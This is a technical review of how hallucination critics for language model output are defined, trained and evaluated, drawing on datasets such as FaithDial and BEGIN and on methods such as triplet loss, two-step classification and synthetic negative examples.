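# Training Hallucination Critics as Binary Classifiers: Negative Examples, Class Imbalance and the Limits of Encoder Models

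## What a hallucination critic decides

Language models often answer from a text that a user or search system supplies, such as an encyclopedia passage or a company report. Their answers can still contain claims that the text does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination critic is a classifier trained to detect them. It takes the supplied text, called the source, and a response, and labels the response either faithful or hallucinated. Developers use critics to clean training data and compare dialogue systems.

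*FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical case. Its dataset consists of dialogues that annotators corrected by hand, and was later used to train a critic called FaithCritic. In one dialogue, a person says they would love to learn to surf but are terrified of sharks, and asks whether the other speaker surfs. The source is a single Wikipedia sentence that defines surfing as a water sport in which the rider travels on the forward or deep face of a moving wave, usually towards the shore. One response begins "I absolutely love to surf" and calls riding the forward face of a wave exhilarating. A critic must label this response *hallucinated* because the speaker's love of surfing isn't in the source, even though the description of the wave is. The corrected response, which a critic must label *faithful*, explains that the speaker is a bot and cannot surf, then rewords the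 definition.

Strictly, the Wikipedia sentence does not mention a bot either. But the FaithDial team wanted the bot to admit that it was a bot, so its annotators accepted remarks that did so. Exceptions like this cause much of the difficulty in defining the task.

### Support and truth

The FaithDial paper formally defines a response *u* as faithful to a source *K* if some non-empty part Γ of *K* entails *u*, written Γ ⊨ *u*. Entailment means that no interpretation makes everything in Γ true and *u* false.

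*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a test that needs no formal logic. A response passes if a generic hearer would affirm it with "According to the source" placed in front. The test allows inference, including arithmetic. For example, if a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968, a response that he was 25 when the album came out passes, although the passage never gives his age.

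Neither definition depends on whether the response is true. The annotation rules in Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, require annotators to mark a claim as supported if the source supports it, even when the claim is clearly wrong. A claim can also be true but unsupported. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a model's summary of a news article about a candidate for mayor of London. The summary correctly gave the year of the election as 2016, which did not appear in the article. The paper called this a factual hallucination and argued that such additions are acceptable when they improve the summary. *TRUE* (2022), which put 11 datasets into one two-label format, applied a stricter standard and judged text only against the source, because judgements about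 the real world vary with the judge's knowledge and beliefs.

In 2020 it made little practical difference whether a critic tested for truth or for support from the source, because over 90% of the additions that Maynez and colleagues found were false anyway. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 summary sentences, some of them written by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. About 12% were fabricated, and another 9% followed from the source only with the help of outside knowledge, so roughly two in five of the sentences that went beyond the source without contradicting it were correct. The two studies differ in task and unit, but the two tests probably disagree far more often now than they did in 2020.

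### Contradicted and not mentioned

A response can fail either because its source contradicts it or because its source neither confirms nor refutes it. This distinction comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Ding and colleagues give an example of contradiction in which the source says José Aldo is defending a belt for the eighth time against Conor McGregor, but the summary says it is McGregor's eighth defence. *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the neutral case with a response that calls Tucson one of the most visited American cities, when its source covers only the size of Tucson's television market.

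Contradictions are rare, making up 0.6% of the development data in that second study, the first version of the BEGIN benchmark, and about 3% of the sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled. A critic with two outputs gives the same label to contradictions and to claims the source does not mention. A reader needs only one sentence of the source to establish a contradiction, but has to go through all of it to establish that a claim is not mentioned.

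### Hard cases for two labels

TRIVIA+, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, gives a whole response the strictest label that any of its sentences received. In their example, a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg counts as hallucinated because the second sentence puts casualties at over 50,000, a figure the source does not give. The source supports the other two sentences. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to answers about long documents, so one ungrounded claim fails the response. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) later kept that test's prompts and updated the judge models.

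The rule that one unsupported claim fails a whole response determines many of the labels. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the human-written dialogues that FaithDial corrects, 42.3% of responses were partly hallucinated and 19.7% wholly so. The rule also makes longer responses more likely to fail. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of lacking support, a response with ten claims would fail about 18% of the time.

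A greeting such as "Hello, nice to meet you" fails the FaithDial definition, read literally, because no part of a source entails it, even though it makes no claim that could lack support. Most benchmarks avoid that result. Jacovi and colleagues pass anything that does not require grounding, and Ding and colleagues put sentences without factual content in a separate class that they don't score. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations, instructs its judges to ignore filler and hedges.

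When the source lacks the answer, "I don't know" may be the best response available. FaithDial's annotators had to admit this in such cases and then continue with something the source did support. But a model that always said "I don't know" would never hallucinate and would be useless. Jacovi and colleagues therefore run a separate check that disqualifies responses that dodge the request. One of their examples is a summary of a wind energy report that says only that wind energy is renewable and clean and has "some challenges too". The summary is fully grounded, so a critic that judges only faithfulness should accept it.

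BEGIN counts the opinion "I love to take walks in the park" as unsupported because no document can verify it. That is reasonable for a bot, since bots don't take walks. *TRUE* excludes opinions and chit-chat from factual information, while FaithDial accepts an opinion if the source supports it.

A summary can state a true fact that is absent from its source. Ding and colleagues cite an article in which Jack Nicklaus first wears a green jacket in 1963 and collects a sixth in 1986. The summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A reader who follows golf would see this as a paraphrase, but other readers would find no mention of six Masters wins in the article. The "generic hearer" of Rashkin and colleagues doesn't settle the case, because the answer depends on which hearer one picks. Ding and colleagues label the sentence as dependent on outside knowledge and exclude such cases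 from their two-way scoring. Chen and colleagues are stricter. When an answer named Pete Docter as Pixar's chief creative officer and the source did not give the title, they marked the sentence "Not Mentioned".

### BEGIN and the third label

BEGIN shows that people struggle to apply these distinctions consistently. In its first version, annotators sorted 8,113 responses from dialogue models into five classes: entailment, hallucination, contradiction, off-topic and generic. The classes overlapped. For example, in a conversation about bees, the reply "They have pretty big personalities" is both generic and off-topic. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), averaged about 0.41 across the annotation questions.

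The final version, published in 2022 as *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, has 12,288 model responses. Three annotators judged each response, and the majority judgment set its label. The team tried finer labels in a pilot but settled on three. Of the responses, 70.1% were not attributable to the source, 23.5% were fully attributable, and 6.4% were generic, meaning too vague to convey anything checkable. Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was 0.7. Annotators also disagree on newer benchmarks. On TRIVIA+, which has four labels and much longer sources, Chen and colleagues measured a Fleiss' kappa (a similar statistic) of 0.46.

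A critic has two outputs, so anyone who uses BEGIN to train or test one must decide where the generic responses go. The choice changes the label shares, here worked out from the published figures:

| Treatment of generic responses | First version (development set): faithful / hallucinated | Final version: faithful / hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Count as hallucinated | 33.6% / 66.4% | 23.5% / 76.5% |
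| Count as faithful | 61.1% / 38.9% | 29.9% / 70.1% |
| Leave out | 46.3% / 53.7% | 25.1% / 74.9% |

In the first version of BEGIN, where 27.5% of responses were generic, the choice determines which class is larger. *TRUE* took the first option for this data and counted only entailed sentences as consistent. This fits poorly with its own exclusion of chit-chat from factual information. The second option is also flawed, because the BEGIN team estimated that 78% of the generic responses in that version may also have contained hallucinated information.

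The choice between the two options affects the critic's task as well as the shares. Under the first option, a critic has to find support in the source, while under the second it has to find an unsupported claim in the response. "That's nice" has no support in the source and makes no unsupported claim, so a critic that labels it correctly under one option is wrong under the other.

### How an encoder produces a label

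Many critics are built on an encoder, a neural network such as BERT or RoBERTa, already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, that processes a whole text at once and turns it into vectors (lists of numbers). The critic's input is the source and the response joined into one sequence, with a marker at the start and another between the two. The encoder splits this sequence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector.

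The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of the others, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. Because both texts are in one sequence, the vector for "1968" in a response can include information from "November 1968" in the source. Attention makes matching words easy to find, but BEGIN's error analysis suggests that a critic can also mistake copied wording for support.

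After the last layer, the vector *h* at the start marker stands for the pair as a whole. A small added layer turns it into a single score, and a squashing function turns the score into a probability:

z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the response is hallucinated. A score of zero gives p = 0.5.

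Training needs a measure of how wrong *p* is. For a two-way label the usual choice is cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 for a hallucinated response and y = 0 for a faithful one, the loss on one example is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the response is hallucinated and the critic gives it p = 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At p = 0.1 it is about 2.30, so a confident mistake produces roughly twenty times the loss of a confident correct answer. The slope of the loss with respect to *z* is p − y. Training repeatedly adjusts the added layer, and usually the encoder too, to lower the average loss over the training examples.

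The result is still a probability, *p*. The critic labels a response *hallucinated* when *p* reaches a threshold and *faithful* otherwise. The obvious threshold is 0.5, but it can be set higher or lower. A lower threshold catches more hallucinated responses but also wrongly rejects more faithful ones. For datasets with a separate development set, *TRUE* used that set to choose the threshold that maximised the geometric mean of the share of inconsistent texts caught and the share of consistent texts accepted.

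The same trade-off exists for a model that returns graded labels. Ding and colleagues ranked their seven classes from contradicting to explicitly supported and varied the cut-off for acceptance. Stricter cut-offs let fewer hallucinations through. With retrieved web pages, GPT-5 reached a hallucination rate below 4% among accepted sentences while accepting more than 60% of all sentences.

### The confusion table

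Once a critic has labelled a set of responses, each response falls into one of four cells. "Positive" here means hallucinated.

| | Critic returns hallucinated | Critic returns faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotators say hallucinated** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Annotators say faithful** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Four scores follow from the counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
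- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

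## A critic trained on corrected dialogues

FaithCritic, which Dziri and colleagues trained on FaithDial, is an encoder with a small added layer, like the one described above. It differs in its training data, which came from an effort to correct an older set of dialogues.

### Correcting Wizard of Wikipedia

In each Wizard of Wikipedia conversation, one person, the seeker, wants to learn about a topic, and another, the wizard, is given a Wikipedia passage to answer from, usually a single sentence. Wizards often ignored the passage and talked about themselves. Dziri and colleagues chose to correct these dialogues instead of collecting new ones because correcting is faster and leaves two versions of the same turn, one hallucinated and one faithful. They also considered two similar datasets, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, but 61.4% of the responses in CMU-DoG and 46.8% in TopicalChat had no faithful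 content, so workers would have had to write replacements from scratch.

Ten crowdworkers edited the wizard's replies. Each had passed a 20-question test, and a linguistics student checked samples of their work every day. For every reply, a worker first recorded whether it contained anything the source did not support and, if so, what kind, such as a personal experience, an opinion or an unsupported fact. If the reply was hallucinated, the worker replaced the unsupported parts with information from the source. If it was generic, such as "That's nice", the worker added some content. If it was faithful but unhelpful, the worker rewrote it to fit what the seeker had said. Workers always had to paraphrase the source, and automatic checks discouraged copying.

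Workers changed 84.7% of the wizards' replies, 21,447 in all. They also rewrote 28.1% of the seekers' lines, because a seeker's next line may no longer make sense after a new reply. In the surfing dialogue, for example, the seeker originally asked where the wizard liked to surf. The edited reply made the wizard a bot that cannot surf, so the worker changed the question to one about waves outside the ocean.

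To check the edits, three new workers judged 500 edited replies. By majority vote, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% of the original wizard replies. About one in eighteen edited replies is therefore mislabeled when used as a faithful example.

Some of the original labels are debatable too. The dataset card, *A Faithful Benchmark for Information-Seeking Dialogue*, includes a turn in which the wizard gives the correct months for a Madonna tour and then asks, "Can you imagine being on the road that long?" The turn is labeled both hallucination and entailment. Since the months are correct, the unsupported part is presumably the question. The worker removed it and specified that the tour began in Montreal on 9 September 2015 and ended in Sydney on 20 March 2016. Another annotator might well have left the original unchanged.

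### From pairs to a verdict

For negative examples, Dziri and colleagues used 14,000 original wizard replies that workers had labelled hallucinated. The 20,000 faithful examples combine original replies that the source entailed with edited ones. FaithDial contains only about 3,900 unedited wizard replies, so edited replies probably make up around four fifths of the faithful class. Hallucinated replies are 41% of all the examples, which is fairly balanced for this field.

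Most of the negative examples have a corrected version in the faithful class with the same source. The critic therefore can't predict much about the label from the source alone, so anything it learns must come from the response or from comparing the response with the source.

The model card for McGill-NLP's *roberta-large-faithcritic* gives an example of the input format, a source followed by a response. The source defines a cardigan as a knitted garment with an open front. The response says that "the old version is the regular one" and has an open front and buttons. It is hallucinated because the source mentions neither buttons nor an old version.

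The critic's input omits the earlier turns of the conversation, which the workers who supplied the labels could read. This matters for short replies and pronouns. In the Madonna example, the source begins with "It", and only the earlier turns show what "it" is. The critic has to accept or reject "The concert started in September" without the context that shows the passage is about concerts.

The encoder is RoBERTa-large, which has about 355 million parameters. According to the paper's appendix, it was trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32 pairs, with the Adam optimiser. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, rose to 0.00001 over the first 6% of steps and then fell linearly. With 34,000 pairs, this comes to roughly 10,600 adjustments, including about 640 for the warm-up. The training command that Dziri and colleagues released with their code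 differs slightly, with batches of 16, a warm-up of 8% and a weight decay of 0.1, which keeps the model's weights small. Anyone reproducing the published scores should probably try both configurations.

The released code computes two scores for each pair, one per label, and picks the label with the higher score. This is equivalent to the single-score version with a threshold of 0.5, because the difference between the two scores serves as *z*. The sample code on the model card loads the encoder without the added layer, so it returns vectors instead of a label. The version in the code repository loads both the encoder and the added layer.

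### What transfers to what

Dziri and colleagues compared four RoBERTa-large models that differed only in their training data. MNLI is a large general-purpose NLI dataset. DNLI and DECODE are dialogue datasets built around contradictions within a conversation. Scores are percent accuracy. No model trained on any of the test datasets except its own.

| Tested on | Trained on FaithCritic | Trained on MNLI | Trained on DNLI | Trained on DECODE |
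|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithCritic | 86.5 | 81.6 | 30.9 | 38.5 |
| BEGIN | 71.6 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 58.8 |
| MNLI | 74.7 | 93.1 | 52.4 | 62.5 |

FaithCritic has the best score on BEGIN, although always answering "hallucinated" would do about as well on the benchmark's final version. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 12.8 F1 points, but the table reports accuracy, and 12.8 is the lead over the DECODE model. The lead over the MNLI model is 10.5 points.

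MNLI's three labels are about equally common. If the test merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one class, as a critic with two outputs seems to require, then always answering "not entailed" would score about 65%, roughly 10 points below FaithCritic's 74.7%. So FaithCritic learned something about entailment in general, but not much.

The DNLI model's 30.9% is strange, because reversing all its answers would give 69.1%. Dziri and colleagues call the transfer poor but don't explain why. One possible reason is that a model trained on contradictions between speakers treats a bot's "it's impossible for me to surf" as a contradiction, although FaithDial counts it as faithful.

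The MNLI model in the table scored 81.6% without training on any FaithDial dialogues. Training on 34,000 purpose-made examples added only 4.9 points. Part of that gain may reflect FaithDial's own rules, such as accepting a bot's statement that it is a bot, which no ordinary NLI dataset would teach, and part may have a less desirable cause.

### Style as a shortcut

The two classes in FaithCritic differ in authorship as well as faithfulness. The original wizards wrote every negative example, while ten crowdworkers, who all followed the same instructions, wrote most of the faithful ones.

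The paper's analysis shows that the two groups sound different. The edited wizard is a bot and often says so. A linguist examined 45 dialogues and found that 48% contained questions the source could not answer. In those dialogues, workers had rewritten about a third of the wizard's replies to admit ignorance and then offer a related fact. In FaithDial, 35.5% of faithful replies include a follow-up question and 18.3% acknowledge what the seeker just said, whereas faithful replies in the original data do little except state information. The edited replies also score low on density, which measures the length of the spans a response copies word for word from its source, while the original replies often score high.

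A classifier could exploit all of these differences, because the cross-entropy loss is the same whether a correct answer came from checking the source or from recognising the writer. If "I'm just a bot" and "did you know" appear mainly in faithful examples, the model can learn to lower *p* whenever they appear. It could also learn to raise *p* for long copied spans, although a sentence copied from the source is about as faithful as a response can be. Such a critic would do well on FaithCritic's test set, which has the same two groups of writers. But it might also accept "I'm a bot, so I can't surf, but did you know that surfing began in Norway?" regardless of the source.

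This is an inference from how the data came about, and Dziri and colleagues did not test it. The simplest test would be a response-only baseline, which is the same model trained on the same replies without the sources. If the test set has the same label shares as the training set, always answering "faithful" would score about 59%. A baseline score near 86.5% would mean that the critic hardly needs the source. A score in between would be harder to interpret, since some clues in the response are legitimate. For example, a critic can reject "I absolutely love to surf" without the source, because no Wikipedia sentence would support it.

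FaithDial stores each original reply beside its edit, which allows a sharper test. An experimenter could make one fact false in a worker's edit while keeping the phrasing, and delete the unsupported part of a wizard's reply while keeping the rest of the phrasing. These changes would alter the verdicts of a critic that checks the source, but not those of one that relies on style. An easier test, which needs no new writing, is to run the critic only on original replies, since the same wizards wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated ones.

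The evidence on whether FaithCritic relies on these writers' habits is mixed. The MNLI model could not have learned those habits and still scored 81.6%, so most of the test set can be solved without them, but FaithCritic may still use them. FaithCritic also flagged far fewer replies from models trained on FaithDial than human judges did. A preference for FaithDial's style would produce this gap, but other causes could too.

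*MedFabric* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested the same problem directly in medicine, using MedHallu, a dataset that pairs correct answers written by people with hallucinated answers written by a language model. A classifier that used only surface features of the text could tell the two apart 80% to 88% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answers in its own style and introduce one small error into each, such as a changed number or a "with" turned into "without". This gave 646 pairs with nearly identical wording. On these, the surface classifier was right between 31% and 56% of the time, which is around chance or worse.

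A fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder fell to a macro F1 (the average of each class's F1) of 33.3, the score for giving every answer the same label. The loss of the style cue is probably not the only reason. There were only 387 training pairs, and a filter had kept only errors that a language model judge missed. The errors were still detectable, since a strong language model given the correct passage scored 91%.

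Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found a related leak in HaluEval, a benchmark whose hallucinated answers came from ChatGPT. They measured only how similar the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers was, without checking any facts, and got an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated response above a random faithful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On two benchmarks of freely generated model responses, the same measure scored about 0.50. Their baseline uses the reference answer, which a critic doesn't have, and their main subject is detectors that read a model's internal states. The result is still a reason to be wary of datasets in which the two classes have different origins.

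### Adding a triplet loss

Yamada and Arase (2025), in *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, changed the training objective instead of the data. They used RAGTruth, in which six language models responded to each input and annotators marked the hallucinated spans, so the hallucinated and non-hallucinated responses come from the same six models. The model that produced a response is still a partial clue to its label, since Mistral-7B produced 244 of the 901 hallucinated responses in their test set and GPT-4 only 35.

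Their training examples are triples of a source, a faithful response and a hallucinated response to the same source. The encoder turns each into a vector: *a* for the source, *g⁺* for the faithful response and *g⁻* for the hallucinated one. The distance between two vectors is one minus their cosine similarity, so it runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions):

d(x, y) = 1 − cos(x, y)

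The triplet loss is

T = max(0, α + d(a, g⁺) − d(a, g⁻))

It falls to zero only when the hallucinated response is farther from the source than the faithful one by at least the margin α, which Yamada and Arase set to 1.0 for RoBERTa-base. If the faithful response is at distance 0.2 and the hallucinated one at 0.9, the loss is 1 + 0.2 − 0.9 = 0.3, and training will keep pushing them apart. The total loss adds the usual cross-entropy term for the label:

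L = T + CE(a ⊕ g)

Here ⊕ concatenates two vectors, and *g* is one of the two responses. Only the classifier runs after training, so a user doesn't need triples.

In the original encoder, faithful and hallucinated responses were about equally far from their sources. Training with the triplet loss clearly separated the two kinds of response but had a smaller effect on the verdicts. The table shows results across all tasks for RoBERTa-base and Phi-3.5-mini, a language model about 30 times as large, with GPT-4o for comparison. Precision, recall and F1 refer to the hallucinated class. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, with 901 hallucinated responses among 2,208.

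| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, cross-entropy only | 78.3 | 58.2 | 66.8 | 30% | 76% |
| RoBERTa-base, with triplet loss | 59.8 | 83.1 | 69.5 | 57% | 70% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, cross-entropy only | 74.0 | 63.8 | 68.5 | 35% | 76% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, with triplet loss | 67.1 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 43% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.3 | 57.3 | 68.8 | 27% | 79% |

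With RoBERTa-base, F1 rose by 2.7 points and accuracy fell by about 6. The model caught about 225 more hallucinated responses but raised about 360 more false alarms. Much of the gain in F1 therefore comes from flagging more responses, which a developer could also do by lowering the plain classifier's threshold. Yamada and Arase do not make that comparison, so it is unclear whether the triplet loss made the critic better at separating the classes. They also found that their critic beats GPT-4o at catching responses with only a few hallucinated words, but this would be expected because it flags twice as many responses.

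The plain classifier's reported recall of 58.2% across all tasks is in doubt. It reportedly caught 90.2% of the 543 hallucinated responses in the data-to-text task and 27.3% of the 198 in summarisation. That is already about 544 of the 901 hallucinated responses across all tasks, or 60%, before counting any caught in question answering. If the true recall is higher than reported, the benefit of the triplet loss is smaller than it looks.

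Speed is the clearer advantage. The RoBERTa critic took 0.03 seconds per response and GPT-4o about 2 seconds.

FaithDial could supply the triples this method needs, since most of its turns have a source, an original reply and an edited reply. Using them might be a bad idea, though, because a loss that pushes the two replies apart would act on every difference between them, including style.

### Asking first whether a claim can be checked

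Another change is to split the verdict in two. *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild* (Zimmerman, Tredup et al., 2024) presents RAGHalu, a critic for customer service chatbots that answer from a company's help articles. Much of what these chatbots say has no factual content. In the data from four companies, 810 of 1,575 annotated sentences were greetings, offers of help and the like.

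RAGHalu works on one sentence at a time. A DeBERTa encoder first decides whether the sentence contains anything that could be true or false. If it does, another DeBERTa encoder, already trained on NLI, decides whether the retrieved articles support it. In the paper's example a customer asks about a car loan. The source says that the bank offers home, auto and personal loans and that a typical 30-year mortgage rate is 5.5%. The bot replies in three sentences:

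- "Sure I can help with that." There is nothing to check, so the sentence goes no further.
- Auto loans are available at rates as low as 5.5%. This can be checked and is unsupported, because the 5.5% applies to mortgages.
- The customer can learn more on the bank's website. This is supported.

The design avoids a problem with BEGIN's generic responses, which is that a critic with two labels has to classify a reply like "That's nice" as either faithful or hallucinated. Opinions still go to the support check, because companies don't want their bots to offer opinions that the articles don't support.

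Zimmerman and colleagues also tried doing both steps at once, using a single encoder with three labels. It tended to confuse unsupported claims with sentences that had nothing to check. Its F1 on unsupported claims was 0.79, against 0.85 for the two-step version, while the scores for supported claims were nearly equal (0.90 and 0.89). The companies' test data contained only about 95 unsupported sentences, so the difference on unsupported claims is not very reliable. When the two-step version's support model received only sentences that really were checkable, its F1 on unsupported claims was 0.93. The drop to 0.85 comes from mistakes in the filter, since an unsupported claim that the filter labels as small talk never reaches the support check.

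The prompted model in the comparison was GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 0.60 on unsupported claims. It was a reasonable choice in 2024, but its score is weak evidence of how well current language models would do.

One of their side experiments is relevant to the problem of style. They trained one version of the support model on four public datasets and others with each dataset left out in turn, then tested every version on the four companies' data. The AUROC averaged 0.95 with all four datasets, and the average was the same without HaluEval, the largest at 20,000 examples. Without Dolly, which had fewer than 900 examples, the average fell to 0.73, and the AUROC on the credit union's data fell to 0.56, barely better than guessing.

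Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that Dolly mattered because they had annotated it by hand under their own rules. Another possible explanation is the way they made its unsupported examples. They left each sentence unchanged and altered the source so that it contradicted the sentence or no longer contained its claim. Nearly every sentence thus appears once with each label, and a model that ignores the source can do little better than chance. None of the other three datasets has this property, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that HaluEval's labels can be predicted from wording alone. The test sets are small, with about 26 checkable sentences for the bank, so the evidence is suggestive at best. But the results are what one would expect if a few hundred examples that require a critic to use the source help more than thousands that don't.

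## Negative examples made by altering text

RAGHalu's support model seems to have learned a good deal from fewer than 900 examples with altered sources. Other teams have used programs to alter text on a far larger scale, mainly because labelled hallucinations were scarce. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, wanted a critic for news summaries but had no training set, and the labels they crowdsourced were too unreliable to use. Natural hallucinations were also uncommon. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, report errors in only 14% of machine-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, so collecting 1,000 negatives would have meant checking about 7,000 summaries.

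Altering a correct text avoids the work of finding and labelling errors, because the change determines both the label and the position of the error. But the label is right only if the original text was faithful and the change made it unfaithful. The critic also has to learn to recognise the error rather than signs of editing.

A news story from *AMRFACT* by Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023) can be used to compare the methods. The story says that the tennis players Martina Hingis and Anna Kournikova will team up again at Wimbledon. Hingis won five grand slam titles in singles and nine in doubles, and received a two-year suspension in 2007 for testing positive for cocaine at Wimbledon. A human-written summary, slightly shortened, reads "Hingis has ended a two-year ban after testing positive for cocaine".

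### Swapped names, numbers and pronouns

The 2019 critic, FactCC, learned from single sentences taken from news articles. A program kept each sentence as a faithful example and added paraphrases, made by translating it into another language and back. It then made negatives with four kinds of edit, shown here on the Hingis sentence where possible:

- **Name:** another name from the article replaces the original, as in "Kournikova has ended a two-year ban".
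- **Number:** another number or date from the article replaces the original, as in "a five-year ban".
- **Pronoun:** "he" replaces "she", for example. The Hingis sentence has no pronoun to swap.
- **Negation:** the program adds or removes "not", as in "Hingis has not ended a two-year ban".

The program also duplicated or deleted random words in both classes, so that the critic would tolerate clumsy machine-written text. The resulting training set for a BERT-base encoder had 1,003,355 examples, 50.2% of them negative.

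The edits cover the errors that Kryściński and colleagues had seen most often in summaries of the time. One real error that a version of FactCC caught looks like a name swap. The article quoted a publicist, Angela Moore, saying that the musician B.B. King was back home with his grandchildren, and the summary said Moore was home with "his grandchildren". But since every replacement name and number comes from the article, the critic isn't trained on invented ones. Most of FactCC's mistakes involved commonsense errors, which people spot easily but are hard to generate with a rule. It also judged one summary sentence at a time, so it missed errors that depend on several sentences.

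The FactCC team gave no figure for how often an edit fails to create an error, which can be hard to judge. In one example from *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023), FactCC's program had replaced "firetruck" with "fire engine". *TrueTeacher* counts this edit as a factual error, though many readers would treat the two words as synonyms.

In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) added names from outside the source, which is a knowledge graph, a set of three-part facts such as "Crescendo, written by, Becca Fitzpatrick". For 60% of the edits, a program replaced a name with one of the same type that appeared neither in the conversation nor in the relevant part of the graph. For the other 40%, it swapped the subject and object, giving "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo". The same edits would give "Serena Williams has ended a two-year ban" and "A two-year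 ban has ended Hingis". The critic labels each word so that a second model can replace the wrong names.

These edits don't produce unsupported claims that involve no names, and reversing a relation doesn't make a statement false when the relation works both ways, as marriage does. A bigger problem is that 54.8% of the human replies in the dialogues the team used, which were treated as clean, mention something that neither the conversation nor the neighbouring facts in the graph support. The critic therefore probably learned to accept many unsupported names.

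The mix of errors in the training data was also unrealistic. The team had people check 1,500 GPT-2 replies. Depending on how the model chose its words, between 70% and 83% of the hallucinated replies only added information from outside the graph, and between 9% and 17% only combined facts from the graph wrongly. In the training data, the second kind made up 40% of the errors.

HERMAN, a 2020 critic for numbers and dates, had a similar problem with its clean text. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) reports that its faithful examples were unedited reference summaries from XSum, a collection of BBC articles, each with its first sentence used as the summary. About three quarters of XSum's reference summaries are noisy or contain unsupported facts.

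### Changes to the source before a model writes

Swapping words in a finished sentence often makes it clumsy. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues avoided this in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* by editing the source and having a model write from the edited version. Their training set, BEGIN-Adversarial, has about 8,000 examples, each labelled attributable, unattributable or generic, as in the BEGIN benchmark.

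The edits to the source text swapped the subject and object, replaced up to two verbs, or replaced up to two names with others of the same type. GPT-2, trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, then wrote a reply based on the edited source. If that source says that Kournikova received the ban, the model might write "Kournikova was banned for two years". The training example pairs this fluent reply with the original source and labels the reply unattributable. The label is wrong if the reply leaves out the altered part, for example by mentioning only that someone tested positive at Wimbledon. The team inspected examples and found that the method "usually" worked, but gave no percentage.

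The team made other negatives by negating human replies or replacing adjectives with their opposites. Negation is risky when the original reply may already be wrong. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example where adding "did not" to a false claim about the actor Michael Sheen makes it correct, and therefore assigns new labels after negating text.

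The last group is off-topic replies taken unchanged from other conversations that began with the same topic word. For example, a conversation whose source only defines surfing might be paired with a reply about the history of surfing. Because only the pairing is wrong, these negatives show no traces of editing.

For the attributable class, the team kept human replies that had no first-person pronouns and shared at least 25% of their words with the source. Shared words don't guarantee that the source supports a reply, and FaithDial's annotators found that most human replies in this dataset were at least partly hallucinated. The filter probably removed many of the hallucinated replies, but it also trained the critic to treat shared wording as a sign of faithfulness.

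The table gives the results on BEGIN's test set for T5-base and RoBERTa-large. MNLI and DNLI are the NLI datasets from the FaithCritic comparison, and AugWow is an artificial dataset for checking facts in dialogue. Macro recall is the share of each class that the critic labels correctly, averaged across classes.

| Training data | T5 macro F1 | T5 macro recall | RoBERTa macro F1 | RoBERTa macro recall |
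|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 34.6 | 47.9 | 36.4 | 51.1 |
| DNLI | 25.6 | 56.5 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| AugWow | 37.8 | 39.8 | 29.7 | 39.2 |
| BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.9 | 47.4 | 41.1 | 46.1 |
| MNLI, then BEGIN-Adversarial | 45.3 | 49.3 | 45.2 | 45.9 |

Training on 8,000 purpose-made examples gave a higher macro F1 than training on the roughly 393,000 examples in MNLI. The gain was 11.3 points with T5 and 4.7 with RoBERTa, or 8.8 if RoBERTa trained on MNLI first. The models trained on DNLI did no better than always answering "unattributable", which would score about 27.5.

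By macro recall, though, MNLI alone is slightly ahead with T5 and clearly ahead with RoBERTa. The likely reason is that the team converted MNLI's "contradiction" label to "unattributable" and its "neutral" label to "generic". A reply that adds an unsupported fact is usually neutral towards its source, so an MNLI model that correctly labelled it "neutral" would be marked wrong on BEGIN, where it counts as unattributable. A critic with two labels would avoid this problem by merging "unattributable" and "generic", and much of BEGIN-Adversarial's lead might then disappear.

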